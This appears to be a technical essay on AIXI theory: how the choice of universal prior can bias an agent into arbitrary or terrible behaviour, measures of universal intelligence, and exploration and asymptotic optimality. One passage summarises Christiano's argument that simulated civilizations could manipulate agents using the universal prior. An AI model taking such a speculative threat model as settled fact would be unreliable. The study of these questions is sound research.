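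Admissibility therefore excludes a rule that most people would consider sensible, but it allows one that ignores the data and estimates every number as 7. This rule has zero risk if all the true values are 7, and any rule that does as well in that case must also guess 7 for practically all data.

### Savage's theorem and what it excludes

Wald took the losses as given. Savage's representation theorem, the 1954 result from the previous section, derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. An act, in Savage's sense, assigns an outcome to each possible state. The agent must be able to rank all acts consistently, and its preference between two acts must not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. There are several more conditions, including one that lets the agent divide the states into events as improbable as it likes. The theorem states that there are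 then a probability distribution $P$ and a utility function $u$ such that, for all acts $f$ and $g$,

$$f \succeq g \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

The expression $f \succeq g$ means that the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. The probabilities come from choices between bets. If the agent would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads, $P$ assigns rain a probability above one half. Comparisons with finer lotteries determine the exact number. Utilities come from gambles. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

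Savage intended the theorem for "small worlds", which are simplified models of a decision. He also connected personal probability with admissibility (Savage, 1972). He described statistics based on personal probability as a natural late development of the ideas of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who had founded a rival school.

The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines an argument that advanced AI systems would behave like expected-utility maximizers because others could otherwise exploit them. It uses a simpler theorem, which takes probabilities as given and requires preferences to satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent that violates transitivity might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the item it started with, three pennies poorer.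 Similar arguments support completeness and independence, though the one for completeness is disputed for AI systems. The closest argument for continuity shows only that an agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small, which is not a guaranteed loss.

Requiring an agent to be optimal for some prior and some utility function rules out dominated choices, provided that the possible worlds and the utility function are fixed. For example, if A and B are the only worlds and the trader wants money, the wasteful policy and paying for a circle of swaps are both dominated.

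It excludes little else, and without those restrictions it does not exclude these either. For any deterministic policy π, we can define a utility function that is 1 for histories in which every action is the one π would take, and 0 for all others. Then π has the highest possible expected utility in every environment and under every prior. The trader, for example, is optimal for a utility function that values making exactly those trades. Bales therefore treats it as a separate premise that knowing an AI system behaves like an expected-utility maximizer helps predict what it will do.

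Leike and Hutter proved that, even when the utility function is fixed to be reward, for any deterministic policy and any finite lifetime there is a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones, as long as the agent follows the policy. By contrast, in the class that contains only worlds A and B, no weights make the wasteful policy optimal, because taking the safe action without a test is better by 0.05 in both worlds.

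## How the prior decides what AIXI does

AIXI's prior depends on the universal Turing machine used to measure program lengths. For a predictor, changing the machine can add only a fixed amount to the bound on its total error. AIXI has no such guarantee, and a bad choice of machine can make it follow almost any policy, even a terrible one, for its whole lifetime.

### The invariance theorem

Suppose $U$ and $V$ are two universal machines. Since $U$ can imitate any machine, there is a fixed string of bits, an interpreter, that makes $U$ behave like $V$. Any program for $V$ becomes a program for $U$ if we put the interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, then for every $x$

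$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The same holds in the other direction, usually with a different constant. This is the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the two machines but not on $x$, so a 1,000-bit interpreter adds at most 1,000 bits to the length of the shortest program for any $x$.

The theorem also applies to prediction. An extra 1,000 bits raise the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by only about 350, so the errors still approach zero.

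The constant can be very large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller gives the example of a string $s$ that records a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine $U_\text{nice}$ almost certainly has no short program for $s$ and gives it a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine, $U_\text{bad}$, outputs $s$ if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, $U_\text{bad}$ runs the remaining bits on $U_\text{nice}$. $U_\text{bad}$ is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability above one half.

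A predictor based on $U_\text{bad}$ would at first assign high probability to $s$. The first bit that differs from $s$ rules out the one-bit program, and from then on the predictor behaves as if it had used $U_\text{nice}$ all along. It recovers because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. AIXI observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it may never see evidence against a mistaken belief about some other action. Leike and Hutter used this limitation to construct universal priors that make AIXI misbehave.

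### The indifference prior

Their indifference prior makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine $U'$, every program starts with $m$ extra bits, $s_1$ to $s_m$. The machine flips the agent's action at each step where the extra bit is 1, and runs the rest of the program $p$ on an ordinary machine $U$ with the flipped actions as input:

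$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:m}) = U(p,\; a_{1:m} \oplus s_{1:m})$$

All $2^m$ strings of extra bits have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the flipped actions are equally likely to be any sequence of $m$ actions. The percepts it should expect therefore do not depend on its choices. Every policy has the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

For example, suppose the agent lives for one step, and in the only environment that matters on $U$, action 0 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0. On $U'$, half the weight goes to a copy of this environment with the actions swapped, so each action has an expected reward of one half. Experience does not help an agent that lives longer, because whether the actions are swapped at one step carries no information about whether they are swapped at the next.

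This prior is easy to object to because the machine $U'$ has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and because the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar problem. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than $m$ bits, the error bound does not guarantee fewer than $m$ mistakes.

### The dogmatic prior

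A much smaller bias is enough to control an agent with an infinite lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, such as always taking the same action, and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and define an environment ν as follows:

- As long as the agent takes the actions that π would take, ν returns percepts with the same probabilities as ξ.
- From the agent's first deviation onward, ν returns a reward of 0 at every step.

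Leike and Hutter work with a class slightly larger than the computable environments. It contains ξ itself, and it contains ν too because π is computable. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture because it includes ξ, which gives every environment in the class some weight. The weights of ν and ξ are in the ratio 1 to ε, so for ε = 0.01, ν has about 99% of the total weight and ξ about 1%.

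Now suppose that AIXI uses $\xi'$ and has followed π up to some history $h$. Both ν and ξ gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$. The weight of ν after this history is

$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h)}{\frac{1}{2}\nu(h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

It stays constant while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ differ only in what happens after the agent deviates from π.

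To find the best action, compare following π with deviating. Following π has the same value in ν and in ξ, so its value in $\xi'$ is $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. Deviating is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value in $\xi'$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

Whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h)$ is greater than ε, the action that π takes is the only optimal one, so AIXI has a reason to deviate from π only if it expects π to earn almost nothing.

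Suppose there are two levers. The left one always gives a reward of 0.1, the right one always gives 1, and π always pulls the left one. After enough pulls, AIXI correctly expects about 0.1 per step from the left lever. With ε = 0.01, it estimates that pulling the right lever is worth at most 0.0099, so it stays with the left one forever and gets a tenth of the attainable reward. A single pull of the right lever would reduce the weight of ν to zero, because a reward of 1 is impossible in ν, but AIXI never makes that pull.

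Leike and Hutter give the example of a prediction task where the reward is 1 for each correct bit and 0 for each wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half.

AIXI does succeed at this task if it has a horizon of 1, meaning it counts only the next reward. When it has learned that π will guess wrong at a step, it expects almost no reward from following π, so it eventually tries the other guess. The resulting reward refutes ν. But an agent with such a short horizon cannot give up reward now for more later, and would play chess as badly as the agent in Hutter's example.

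The bias in the dogmatic prior is small when measured in bits. An interpreter that runs the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one needs at most $\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 bits for ε = 0.000001. Adding 7 bits raises the bound on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by about 2.4, but it can leave AIXI with an average reward barely above 0.01 when 1 was available.

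The theorem requires π to keep earning more than ε, but discounting lets AIXI closely imitate any computable policy. Leike and Hutter proved that for any such policy and any margin, there is a universal prior that puts AIXI's value at the start within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. If γ = 0.99 and the margin is 0.01, only the first 459 steps matter. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of them, so we can choose an ε below the lowest of these values. This ε may be tiny, and the prior would then need many more than 7 bits.

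### Legg–Hutter intelligence

The choice of prior also affects how we measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy's score is its average value over all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi$$

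A policy with the highest possible score is balanced Pareto optimal. It may do worse than another policy in some environments, but its gains in other environments must be at least as large as its losses when both are weighted by the prior. This property is equivalent to Bayes-optimality at the start of the agent's life. Unlike ordinary Pareto optimality, it can distinguish between policies even when the class of environments is very large, but it depends on the prior.

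Heaven and hell both have positive weight, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that agents' relative scores can change with the reference machine, but reports that the ranking of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But if all universal machines are allowed, the scores can change enormously.

For any version of the measure, Leike and Hutter proved that some universal prior makes AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They take a computable policy whose score is nearly as low as possible and make AIXI imitate it with a dogmatic prior. (A finite table of actions is enough for such a policy.)

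We can also keep AIXI as it is and change the intelligence measure. Suppose we put a weight of 0.999 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, and spread the remaining 0.001 over all environments in the usual way. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a measure on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

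AIXI's top score is therefore guaranteed only if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under weak technical conditions, every intelligence measure that averages performance over environments equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor.

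### The search for a natural machine

The machines behind these results are contrived, so an obvious reply is to require a natural one. Müller tried to define naturalness by how hard a machine is to emulate. Making $U_\text{bad}$ behave like $U_\text{nice}$ takes one bit, but the reverse takes about a million.

This suggests a random walk between universal machines. After a universal machine reads one bit, it waits for the rest of its program, and we can treat the waiting machine as a new machine. Each random bit therefore leads to another machine, and we restrict the walk to universal ones. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, it would rarely visit machines that are hard to reach, and the frequencies could serve as weights for averaging over all machines.

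Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. The proof uses an infinite sequence of universal machines in which each machine leads to the next, with probabilities 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that enters the sequence has at least that chance of never leaving it. Some restricted sets of machines have stable frequencies, but somebody has to choose the set, and renaming the outputs of all the machines in one set gives another that works equally well.

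Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for a similar reason. A description of a gas, for example, can list positions before velocities or velocities before positions, and neither order is correct. Müller's proof covers only the random walk, and the broader claim rests on this informal argument. If the claim is right, no machine is uniquely natural, but a designer may need only a machine without gross biases.

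One could instead require the machine to have particular properties. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proposes treating rewards and punishments symmetrically. Rewards can be negative in this setting, and each agent has a dual, which acts as the agent would if every reward it had seen had the opposite sign. On a symmetric machine, the scores of an agent and its dual add up to zero. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0, halfway between the best and worst possible scores. This requirement is sensible, but it leaves a great many machines, because we can make any machine symmetric by adding to each program one bit that determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards.

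Another requirement is that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since its construction uses an interpreter of $m$ bits, or a million bits for a life of a million steps. It does not reliably exclude dogmatic priors. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes 7 bits when ε = 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, which takes few bits if all three are simple. The requirement also leaves open the original problem of choosing a machine, since the reference machine must be chosen too.

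People could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a "Schelling point", a choice people can converge on because it stands out. Differences in background knowledge then go into a separate input, which the error bounds account for explicitly, and the exact choice of machine matters little. This is reasonable for prediction, where a few bits make little difference. For an agent, the machine would also need to be free of dogmatic biases, which agreement alone doesn't ensure.

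In a discussion of Leike and Hutter's results on the forum LessWrong, some members guessed that an ordinary programming language such as C++ would be safe, because the problem seems to require a language designed to cause it. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had a proof.

Even a natural machine could arguably give weight to something like the dogmatic environment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that some short programs simulate entire universes in which civilizations evolve. Such a civilization might try to influence anyone who uses the universal prior by simulating our world many times up to an important decision and then changing what happens next. If a program that picks out one of these simulations is about as short as the program for the real world, the prior assigns significant probability to the simulators carrying out their threats and promises.

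Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, at first rejected this argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth accepts that it has no obvious logical flaw, but lists many things that would have to be true. The other universe must be simple, it must produce intelligent life fairly early, and that life must have a strong interest in influencing other universes and enough computing power to do so. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not harmful in practice.

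### Accepting that priors are subjective

Genewein and colleagues describe the universal prior as mathematically motivated from first principles and not arbitrary. Those principles may justify giving more weight to shorter programs, but they do not determine the machine on which to measure length, so the prior depends on which machine is chosen. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* suggests that this dependence could be useful. For example, one could measure an agent's chess ability by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs.

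Wyeth defended AIXI along similar lines in January 2025. On this view, no prior represents pure ignorance, and choosing a machine builds in some knowledge, just as a concept can be simple to state in one language and complicated in another. The view also holds that an agent behaves sensibly when it refuses an experiment because it expects a disaster. Wyeth also argued that designers can correct a mistaken prior. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, so designers can give it a record of interactions that includes other actions. In the lever example, a record of one pull of the right lever would be enough.

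This works if the record includes the right actions. Another dogmatic environment could have no penalty for the first thousand deviations and a penalty for the next one, and a record with a thousand or fewer deviations would not rule it out. A LessWrong commenter gave a more worrying example, a prior with a large weight on an environment that looks like our universe except that blowing up the sun brings great benefits. Testing this would require blowing up the sun, which no acceptable training would include.

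Another commenter saw nothing wrong with AIXI's behaviour, since it is right to avoid a probable hell. The reply was that hell is probable only because somebody chose a machine that makes it probable. Both points seem correct. AIXI draws the right conclusion from the dogmatic prior, but a universal prior need not reflect any evidence or considered judgement about the world. Wyeth's defence is convincing for priors that do reflect such a judgement, and the main task is then to choose the prior.

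Exploration makes an agent less dependent on its prior, but the agent still needs a good one. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is. An agent that explores at a fixed rate regardless of its prior would eventually run it.

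## Convergence and asymptotic optimality

If an agent's prior gives positive weight to the true environment μ, its predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate with experience, whichever universal machine its designer chose. But its predictions about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. Some agents explore enough to correct those predictions too, and their value approaches the best still attainable, though that much exploration is dangerous in an environment with traps.

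### What an agent learns from its own actions

Realizability implies that $\xi \ge w(\mu)\,\mu$ for any sequence of percepts. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\mu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})}{\xi(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})} \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

The left side is a sum with one term per step. Each term compares the probabilities that μ and ξ gave to the percept at that step. The average of a term under μ is the relative entropy, a standard measure of prediction error that is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. The agent's total expected error over its lifetime is therefore at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

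If μ has a weight of $2^{-100}$, this bound is about 69. Each time an agent gives a probability of one half to a percept that is certain under μ, its error is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the bound allows 100 such steps. Leike gives a simple version of the argument for deterministic environments. Whenever the percept to which ξ gives the highest probability fails to appear, ξ gave the actual percept a probability of at most one half, so the weight of μ at least doubles. It can double only 100 times before it reaches 1. Neither argument limits how late the errors can occur.

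David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962. If ξ gives positive probability to every event that μ does, which realizability ensures, then the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event approaches zero with probability 1. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite future. For example, if all ravens are black, a predictor that observes one raven after another will give that hypothesis a probability that approaches 1, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

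Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between a policy's values in ξ and μ cannot exceed this largest difference in probabilities. Hence, for the policy π that the agent actually follows,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Under realizability, AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so it cannot go on forever expecting much more reward than it gets. This rules out a lasting optimizer's curse.

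The agent can still fail to identify μ, because every probability in the bound is conditional on the actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ that the agent took. Environments that assign the same probabilities under those actions keep their relative weights. For example, the agent with the dogmatic prior never corrects its mistake about the right lever.

### A good lever abandoned

This kind of failure can happen even when the prior is correct. Suppose a player has two levers. The left lever pays 1 with probability 1/2. The right lever pays 1 with probability 2/3 if it is good and 1/3 if it is bad, and a fair coin decided which it is. The player knows all of this except how the coin landed, so the prior is correct.

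Each payout from the right lever doubles the odds that it is good, and each failure halves them. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull the right lever until failures outnumber payouts by five, and then switch to the left lever permanently. At that point the odds that the right lever is good are 1 to 32, and the expected loss from pulling it again exceeds the expected gain from what the agent might learn. Pulling the left lever gives no information about the right one, so the odds never change again.

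If the right lever is good, the probability that failures ever lead successes by five is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. The player then gives up on it and averages 1/2 forever, when the right lever would have averaged 2/3. A less patient player with γ = 0.9 gives up when failures lead by two, which happens a quarter of the time with a good lever.

The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that optimal experimentation does not generally guarantee finding the best option. In his example, a seller chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. A seller who experiments optimally still has a positive probability of settling on the less profitable price.

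The player in the lever example made no error of judgement. On average, one in 33 players who give up on the right-hand lever is wrong, as the odds imply.

### The self-optimizing theorem

Hutter proved in 2002 that a Bayes-optimal agent will learn to act optimally if the problem and the data allow it. Suppose some policy π has generated the history so far by acting in μ. Suppose also that there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that, in every environment ν in the class,

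$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^{\pi_t}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

on these histories. Then the gap between the best value in μ and the value of the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi^*$ also approaches zero on these histories. This is the self-optimizing theorem.

The main step of the proof again uses the fact that a policy's value in ξ is an average. All values below are taken after the history $h_{<t}$, and $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$ is the weight of ν at that point.

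$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\big[V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big[V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big[V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_t}\big]$$

The first inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, and the second because $\pi_\xi^*$ has the highest average value. The right side approaches zero by assumption. With probability 1, the weight of μ stays above some positive number, so the gap in μ must approach zero too.

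Leike writes that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's book is not very explicit about where the histories come from. A policy π generates them, and it need not be the agent's own. If π explores thoroughly, a Bayesian agent learns enough from these histories to act optimally. This supports Wyeth's proposal to correct AIXI's prior with a record of interactions. The theorem does not imply that AIXI would collect such a record itself.

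Ergodic Markov decision processes are one class that meets the conditions if the agent's horizon grows with its age. These environments have no traps, and the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The growing horizon matters because learning takes time. With γ = 0.99, a hundred steps of finding out which lever is better account for 63% of the agent's value, however old it is. If the horizon grows without limit, the same hundred steps eventually account for almost none of it. For geometric discounting, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues concede in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that there may be no widely recognized class that meets the conditions.

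The conditions fail for the class of all computable environments when AIXI generates the histories. AIXI may have stopped trying some action long ago. Its history then fits both an environment where that action now brings full reward and one where it brings nothing, and no policy is close to optimal in both.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked for a guarantee about the history that an agent produces itself. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every μ in the class,

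$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 when π acts in μ. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps approaches zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\big] \to 0$$

The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, provided that the fraction of steps on which they occur approaches zero. For example, an agent that pulls a bad lever at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps, or 0.1%, and the fraction keeps falling. A third version, asymptotic optimality in mean, requires only that the expected gap at step $t$ approach zero.

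These definitions depend on the class of environments, because the policy has to succeed in every environment in the class. Unlike Bayes-optimality, they do not involve a prior.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the reason with a small example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step $i$, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 never gives a reward, and a weight of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ Its discount factor is 0.9.

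At step 0, trying action 1 is worth at least 0.5875 and always taking action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the weight on "never" becomes 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent will not try again, even if action 1 starts to give reward at step 101.

Orseau proved that no prior over all computable environments avoids this. In the version Leike presents, action β gives a reward of 1/2 in μ. Action α starts an expedition that gives no reward and lasts so long that an agent setting out at step $t$ has a value of at most $1/t$. With γ = 0.99, an expedition starting at step 1,000 must last nearly 700 steps. Suppose AIXI set out on infinitely many expeditions.

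- Its true value at the start of each expedition would approach zero.
- Since AIXI learns the value of its own policy, its estimate at those moments would approach zero too.
- But μ is deterministic, so its weight never falls below $w(\mu)$ while the agent is in μ. Taking β forever is worth 1/2 in μ, so AIXI always has an option that it values at $w(\mu)/2$ or more.

These cannot all be true, so AIXI explores only finitely many times. A second environment can match μ until AIXI has stopped exploring, and then give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes α. There, AIXI keeps taking β forever and gets 1/2 each time, half of what it could get. The average gap does not shrink either, so AIXI also fails weak asymptotic optimality.

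### Deterministic policies and the length of the horizon

Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result from Bayesian agents to every deterministic policy. Suppose that "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop taking "down" for stretches that cover a quarter of its discounted future (29 steps for γ = 0.99), since each would lower its value by at least 1/8. Let $T$ be a step after which it never starts such a stretch. Another environment can behave identically until $T$ but pay 1 for "down" after any such stretch that begins later. The policy never takes that stretch, so its value stays at 1/2 or less while the best is at least 3/4.

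Their abstract states that no agent can satisfy the strong version, but Leike stresses that the proof covers only deterministic policies. The proof needs a fixed step $T$ after which the agent stops exploring. A policy that chooses at random can explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This probability approaches zero, but the policy never stops exploring. It explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the expected number grows without limit.

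Whether an agent can be asymptotically optimal also depends on the discount function. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, then at step $t$ half of the remaining weight lies beyond step $2t$. The agent may have to explore from step $t$ to step $2t$ to discover something important, which would take up half of its first $2t$ steps. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal with these weights.

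For geometric discounting, where the horizon stays constant, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It keeps a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log n$ steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, and sooner or later one happens to match the best policy for long enough to refute a wrong model. Exploration still takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

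The agent may take a very long time to try a particular sequence of actions. Random choices between two actions produce a given sequence of 20 about once in a million attempts, and this agent would need more than $10^{500}$ steps to explore for a million of them.

### Agents that explore on purpose

Later agents direct their exploration at what they are uncertain about. BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced in 2014, normally acts like AIXI. But whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it spends a whole effective horizon following the policy that it expects to change its weights most.

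Researchers measure how much an agent learns by the relative entropy between its new weights and its old ones. In the two-world example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a perfectly reliable test has an expected gain of about 0.33. The entropy of the agent's prior limits the total it can expect to learn in its lifetime, so if that entropy is finite, exploration becomes increasingly rare. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

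A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and acts optimally for that environment over an effective horizon before drawing again. Because the weight of μ stays above some positive number, the agent draws μ infinitely often and learns the results of the optimal policy well. An environment that wrongly predicts higher reward loses weight when the agent draws it and tests that prediction. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in 2016 that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in all computable environments, including random ones.

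*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented the first agent shown to meet the strong standard in this class, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. At each step, Inq can follow an exploratory expedition of any length. The probability that it follows a given $m$-step expedition is proportional to the expedition's expected information gain, up to a limit of $\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$. Inq chooses again at each step whether to continue, so it rarely completes a long expedition, but it always has some chance of doing so while there is something to learn.

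The proof first shows that with a finite-entropy prior, the expected information gain and the probability of exploring both approach zero. This can happen only if the agent's predictions have become accurate even for the most informative expeditions, and therefore for every policy over any fixed number of steps. The best policy in ξ is then nearly optimal in μ.

The proof also requires that the agent not become ever more farsighted as it ages, a condition that geometric discounting satisfies. Without this condition, the span of future that matters to the agent might grow faster than the agent can learn, and Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent could meet the strong standard. They tested an approximate version of Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids with one cell that dispenses rewards. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 ×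 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which tended to act at random when the environment it had sampled placed the dispenser too far away to plan for.

### Self-AIXI and AIQI

AIXI plans through every possible future. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns to predict its own actions. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies. For each action, it estimates how much reward it would get if it then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice improves slightly on its predicted behaviour, and it then learns to predict the improved behaviour.

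Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected value in ξ converges to AIXI's if the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the difference between the best value in ξ and the value of its policy. The condition requires that the average shortfall after the worst possible next action be less than $1/\gamma$ times the average shortfall after the action the agent takes. With γ = 0.99, the first average can be only about 1% larger than the second. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases. The assumption is strong because it concerns actions the agent does not take, about which it has the least evidence.

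Kim and Lee removed the assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action at a small fixed rate. They used the same idea for a new agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which has no model of the environment. For each action, AIQI predicts its own discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest prediction, and otherwise it picks one at random. The reward over $H$ steps becomes known only $H$ steps later, so AIQI uses $N$ predictors in rotation, each learning from every $N$th step.

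The guarantee is strong asymptotic ε-optimality. For any ε > 0, AIQI's parameters can be set so that, in every environment ν in the class and with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\big] \le \varepsilon$$

This means that the gap eventually falls below any number greater than ε and stays there. The sufficient conditions are

$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \gamma^H \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad N \ge H + \log_\gamma \frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

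with $H$ the smallest whole number that satisfies the third. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, AIQI may explore at most once in 10,000 steps on average. It must distinguish at least 10,000 levels of reward, look 917 steps ahead and use at least 1,307 predictors.

AIQI also requires its own version of realizability. Its predictors must give positive weight to the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on how AIQI will act. Kim and Lee point to an existing construction that can satisfy this condition.

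AIXI can learn to act optimally from another policy's exploration where the self-optimizing theorem applies, but it may not explore enough itself. AIQI explores enough, but Kim and Lee proved that it can fail to learn from another policy's record even when a self-optimizing policy exists. It learns from such a record how much reward follows each action if the other policy then continues. These estimates can favour the wrong action for an agent that would continue differently.

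### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best value attainable from its present history. Once an agent has led itself into hell, all policies are equally good, so anything it does is optimal. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives 0 forever after is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal. AIXI in Orseau's example gets 1/2 forever but is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it could still do better.

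Lattimore and Hutter regarded this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. In the heaven-and-hell example, no policy is sure to avoid the trap in both environments.

An agent can fall into a trap and still meet the standard, and Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that meeting it leads agents into traps. Suppose an agent often stands at the edge of a cliff, and that from some point on it never jumps. Let ν be an environment that is identical to μ until the agent's next jump after that point, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If μ is computable, so is ν. The agent never jumps again, so it has the same experience in both. But in ν, a jump would be worth 1 every time the agent stands at the edge, and the agent's actual value remains lower. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal in ν.

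To satisfy the standard in every computable environment, the agent has to keep jumping for as long as it can. By the same argument, if a recognizable situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out every computable plan of any fixed length in that situation infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

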